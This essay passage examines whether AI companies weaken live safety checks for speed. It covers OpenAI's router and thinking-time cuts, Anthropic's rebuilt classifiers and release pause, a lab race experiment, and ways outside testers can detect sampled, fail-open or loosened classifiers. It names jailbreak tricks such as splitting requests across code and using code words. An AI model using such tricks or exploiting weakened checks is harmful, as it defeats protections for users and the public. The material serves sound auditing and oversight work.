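
If WIRED's source is right, this is rare evidence that an AI company lost users by making them wait. But WIRED gives no figures, and the router changed the answers as well as the delay. The router also launched with GPT-5, which some users found cold. Separating these causes would require a test that varied only the wait.

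The delay was also far longer than the delay most safety checks add. In the physics test described earlier, GPT-5 typically took 8.5 seconds longer to begin answering at medium reasoning effort than at minimal effort, 17 times the delay from a half-second check.

Chris Clark, an executive at OpenRouter, which connects developers to many AI models, told WIRED that showing "thinking dots for 20 seconds" puts people off. Clark added that general chatbots compete with Google Search, which has always put speed first. The competitive pressure Clark describes comes from a search engine rather than from chatbots that have dropped their safety checks.

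The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* notes that the router had also been a safety feature for people in distress. But OpenAI had already moved those conversations to Instant in October, so the December change probably made little difference to them. The change more likely reduced safety for free users in general, because they now received fewer answers from reasoning models, which OpenAI itself says apply safety guidelines more consistently. OpenAI defended the change by saying that GPT-5.2 Instant scored better on safety benchmarks, but The Decoder doesn't report which model OpenAI compared it with.

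### Less time to think

OpenAI has also shortened the wait for people who choose reasoning models. On 10 January 2026 it reduced two of ChatGPT's thinking-time settings because it had seen that users preferred faster responses. It reduced the standard setting again on 3 February after more tests. Users can also end the reasoning early with an "Answer now" button.

The main purpose of thinking time is to produce better answers, not to check safety. But if reasoning helps a model follow its safety rules, shortening it could make answers less safe. A company that cuts thinking time for impatient users could therefore weaken safety without changing its classifiers, and an audit that covered only the named checks would miss it. OpenAI's note on the change discusses answer quality and speed but includes no safety results.

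OpenAI's users don't all want the same speed. When OpenAI introduced the router, use of reasoning models among Plus subscribers rose from 7 to 24 percent, and the company kept the router for them. In 2025 it also offered paying subscribers o3-pro, a model that could take minutes to answer, and recommended it for difficult questions where reliability mattered more than speed. Subscribers may therefore tolerate a slow check that a company removes for free users.

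### Checks that became cheaper

Anthropic could have removed its expensive first classifiers for weapons-related requests, but instead rebuilt them to need far less computation.

The new version had to be harder to get past and use less computing power. Attackers had learned to hide a harmful request in scattered pieces of computer code, or to have Claude use code words, such as "food flavorings" for chemical ingredients. Anthropic first dealt with these tricks, which took more computing power, and then looked for ways to use less. Testers later spent more than 1,700 hours on 198,000 attempts to get past the finished system. They found one serious vulnerability and no method that worked across many questions.

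These are Anthropic's own results, but they show that a company can lower the cost of a check without lowering its standard. Anthropic said it did the work because of computing costs and users' frustration with refusals. It did not cite waiting time or competition as reasons.

Claude Code's auto mode is a similar case, since it was both faster and safer than permission prompts in Anthropic's tests.

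Fast answers, a feature that OpenAI added to ChatGPT in April 2026, is harder to classify. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Release Notes*, it gives quicker replies to common questions, such as which football team has won the most Super Bowls, when ChatGPT has a "high-confidence answer ready". The announcement doesn't mention safety checks. If OpenAI prepares the answers in advance, it can check each one without delaying users. If a model writes them on demand, skipping a check would be one way to speed them up. Buyers of any paid fast mode have the same reason to ask whether the time saved comes from the model, the hardware or the checks.

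### A release held back

In November 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused general release of new frontier models, its most capable ones, until it could improve the classifiers that detect misuse. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that the classifiers "were not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require".

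News coverage partly confused this pause on releases, which depended on the classifiers, with another delay announced in the same essay. Anthropic was also postponing the training of its next model by at least six weeks, for reasons unrelated to the classifiers. Amodei said no particular incident had prompted that decision, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

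The pause doesn't make anyone wait longer for an answer from an existing model. It is still relevant to checks on live traffic, because Anthropic delayed a product rather than launch it with a check that it considered too weak. (Cutting short the tests before a launch is a different kind of delay again, since users never wait for those tests.)

Amodei described such delays as costly but gave no figure. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose. The shares had been trading for only eleven days, and a single day's movement can't prove that investors liked the pause, but it is evidence against the idea that they always punish a company for slowing down.

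In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) accepts that commercial competition can push safety standards down, but argues that companies also compete to look responsible. He asks new employees who joined Anthropic because of one of its safety practices to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He writes that those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. His evidence is his own experience, and he has an obvious interest in the conclusion.

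The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when it hurts the company in the short term and sometimes doesn't. He also objects that a leading company pulls its rivals into a faster race, even if it improves their safety practices. This mechanism also works less well for checks on live traffic, because a job applicant can read about a pause in the news but is unlikely to hear that an existing classifier now examines less traffic.

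The table sorts the cases by what happened to the check.

| Outcome | Case | Evidence that speed or competition was the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Removed | Automatic switching to reasoning models for free users, December 2025 | WIRED's unnamed source reported a loss of daily users, but cost is a rival explanation |
| Possibly weakened | Shorter thinking times, January and February 2026 | OpenAI cited users' preference for speed, but published no effect on safety |
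| Moved to a faster model | Conversations showing distress, October 2025 | OpenAI cited speed, along with equal performance |
| Made cheaper | Anthropic's classifiers, 2025–2026 | None, since Anthropic cited computing costs and refusals |
| Kept at a cost | Anthropic's pause on general releases, November 2026 | None for a cut, since Anthropic accepted the delay |

Speed influenced at least two of these decisions. But the evidence doesn't show that any of the companies cut a check because it was losing users to a rival without one, which the third premise of the impatience argument requires.

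### A laboratory race

Companies rarely explain how they respond to rivals, so researchers have studied the question with a game. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired up paid online participants, each playing a company in a technology race. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development, then saw each other's choice.

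Choosing Safe moved a player forward 1 step, while choosing Unsafe moved them 1.5 steps and paid slightly more each round. The game lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

The danger was a setback that could wipe out everything a winning or tied player had earned in the game. Its probability was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. With a 60 percent maximum, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30 percent chance of losing everything.

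Fernández Domingos and Han's formulas give the average points a player could expect from always making the same choice.

| Maximum risk | Safe against a Safe rival | Unsafe against a Safe rival | Safe against an Unsafe rival | Unsafe against an Unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 5.4 | 61.2 |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 5.4 | 27.2 |
| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 5.4 | 6.8 |

When the maximum risk is 60 or 90 percent, a player who expects the rival to play Safe does best by playing Safe too. But a Safe player loses the prize if the rival plays Unsafe, so against an Unsafe rival, playing Unsafe scores slightly more even at 90 percent (6.8 points, compared with 5.4 for playing Safe). Two players who distrust each other can therefore both end up with a small fraction of what they would have scored if both had played Safe.

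The 338 participants in the main analysis chose Unsafe 58 percent of the time on average. The average was 64 percent at the lowest maximum risk and about 56 percent at each of the two higher levels. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would play more safely with a maximum risk of 90 percent than with one of 60 percent, and that people's general attitude to risk would predict their choices, but neither prediction held.

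The rival's previous move was a much better predictor. The odds of a player choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just chosen it, after accounting for the player's own last move and position in the race. A player who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time would then choose it about 70 percent of the time.

The finding in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe choices, has weaker support. It holds mainly in rounds after both players chose Safe, where being one step behind would raise a 50 percent chance of choosing Unsafe to about 57 percent. This effect is barely statistically significant in one version of the full model (p = .048) and not significant in the other (p = .113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect is reversed, with those in the lead more likely to choose it again. In the simpler model, which averages over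 these situations, being ahead is associated with slightly more Unsafe choices, but the difference could be due to chance.

Fernández Domingos and Han did not plan the analysis of rivals' moves and race position before collecting the data, and they warn that it doesn't establish cause and effect. Every participant faced a rival, so the experiment can't show whether competition made people act less safely than they would have alone.

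A product team deciding whether to use a classifier is in a different position from the game's players. The game was about the speed of development, not of responses, and whoever was ahead won the whole prize. Unsafe development made players 50 percent faster, whereas removing a half-second check from a ten-second answer saves 5 percent of the time. Players risked their own winnings, while much of the harm from a missing safety check falls on other people, which could make a company more willing to take the risk. Companies also have lawyers, regulators and reputations, which the game left out.

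The tendency to copy a rival carries over best, and it depends on how the rival's actions appear from outside. A product team can time a competitor's chatbot but usually can't see which checks it runs. If the chatbot is faster because of better hardware, the team might think it skips a check and remove their own. Fernández Domingos and Han recommend transparency, monitoring and credible commitments to safe development, which would make that mistake less likely.

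### What holds a check in place

A contract can give a customer a reason to leave a slow check on. For example, a customer who switches to Microsoft's asynchronous filter, which removes the delay, may lose some copyright protection. But if a large customer's contract demands a guaranteed response time and no particular check, the supplier has a reason to give its checks less time and let them fail open.

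Liability makes a company pay for more of the harm that a missing check causes. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging inadequate safeguards after OpenAI's AI agents broke into another company's systems during a security test. The case isn't about a check that OpenAI cut to save time, but a successful claim would make weak safeguards more expensive for every developer.

In the essay, which Mowshowitz quotes at length, Amodei argues that AI companies should be liable when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they obeyed every AI law. Under that standard, an internal message proposing to cut an effective check to save half a second could become damaging evidence. But a fault-based rule leaves victims without compensation when the company was careful. Mowshowitz and Amodei both conclude that liability isn't enough without regulation.

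Some state laws, such as California's SB 53, require large AI developers to publish a safety framework. How well the framework protects a safety check depends on its wording. If a developer promises that "classifiers monitor harmful requests", it could reduce monitoring from all requests to one in ten without breaking that promise. A promise to check every request, with a stated limit on how many may go through unchecked, would be much harder to weaken quietly.

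Amodei's proposals for federal law have five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, independent evaluators inside companies, limits on AI systems that improve themselves, and control over the pace of development. None specifically covers checks on live traffic, though auditors could examine those checks. He also suggests blocking the deployment of highly capable models whose safeguards have not kept up. Such a rule would put pressure on companies before launch, but unless it also covered later changes, a company could pass with a strict classifier and loosen it a month after launch. European payment law avoids this gap because its requirement applies to each payment.

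Outside evaluators could fill part of this gap. Anthropic has given outside organisations, including the AI testing group METR, access similar to that of its employees. Someone with that access could compare how much traffic a classifier covers today with how much it covered at launch, which no customer can do.

### Signs of a weakened check

An outsider can still learn something about how a check was weakened by sending the same test prompts every week and recording which ones get through, because different ways of weakening a check produce different patterns.

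| Change | What a tester would see | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The check runs on only a sample of requests | The same prompt is blocked on some attempts and answered on others | The model's own refusals vary at random |
| The company raises the threshold for blocking | Blatant prompts still fail, but borderline ones now pass every time | A better classifier makes fewer mistakes |
| The check times out and fails open | More prompts pass at busy hours, or when they are very long | The classifier is less accurate on long texts |
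| Some users are exempt | Prompts pass on one plan or in a fast mode, but not on another | Each plan uses a different model |
| The check moves to after display | Text appears and then vanishes | The connection failed |

Testers need to repeat each prompt to detect sampling. If a check that used to block a prompt every time now runs on 80 percent of requests, five attempts in a row would all be blocked about a third of the time, and the tester would notice nothing. Twenty in a row would all be blocked only about 1 percent of the time.

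To detect a raised threshold, a tester instead needs many different prompts. By the rule of thumb used earlier, detecting a fall in the share blocked from 90 to 80 percent takes about 200 prompts before the change and 200 after it. The tester should also work out whether the check or the model refused. When a classifier blocks an answer, the answer often stops halfway or a fixed message replaces it, whereas a model usually refuses in its own words.

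Response times are another clue. In a cascade, requests held for the second check take longer than ordinary ones. If that gap disappears and more of the test prompts get through, the company may have removed the second check. If the prompts are still blocked despite the shorter wait, it has probably just made the check faster.

Testers can't responsibly ask for real weapons instructions, and a company might ban them if they did. They can instead ask harmless questions that a classifier tends to block by mistake, such as some about chemistry. But fewer mistaken blocks could mean either that the classifier has improved or that it now lets everything through. Anthropic's refusals fell when it rebuilt its classifiers, and a tester using only harmless questions could not have told whether the company had improved the classifiers or cut them. The attack tests showed that protection had not suffered.

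A company's documents can also reveal a change in its safety checks. When a company replaces a slow check with a faster one, readers should look for a direct comparison of the two, which OpenAI's October addendum lacked. A published count of blocked requests is informative only if the company also publishes the share of traffic it checked. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its o4-mini model within a week because its automated monitoring had flagged more content than usual. If that monitoring had covered only half as much traffic, it would have flagged about half as much, and the problem might have looked like an improvement.

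Some reductions are accidental. When OpenAI shortened two of its thinking-time settings in January 2026, it unintentionally shortened a third, the one for users who had chosen extended reasoning, and didn't restore it until 4 February, 25 days later. A similar mistake in a safety check's time limit would be harder to spot, because users would see only that answers arrived slightly sooner.
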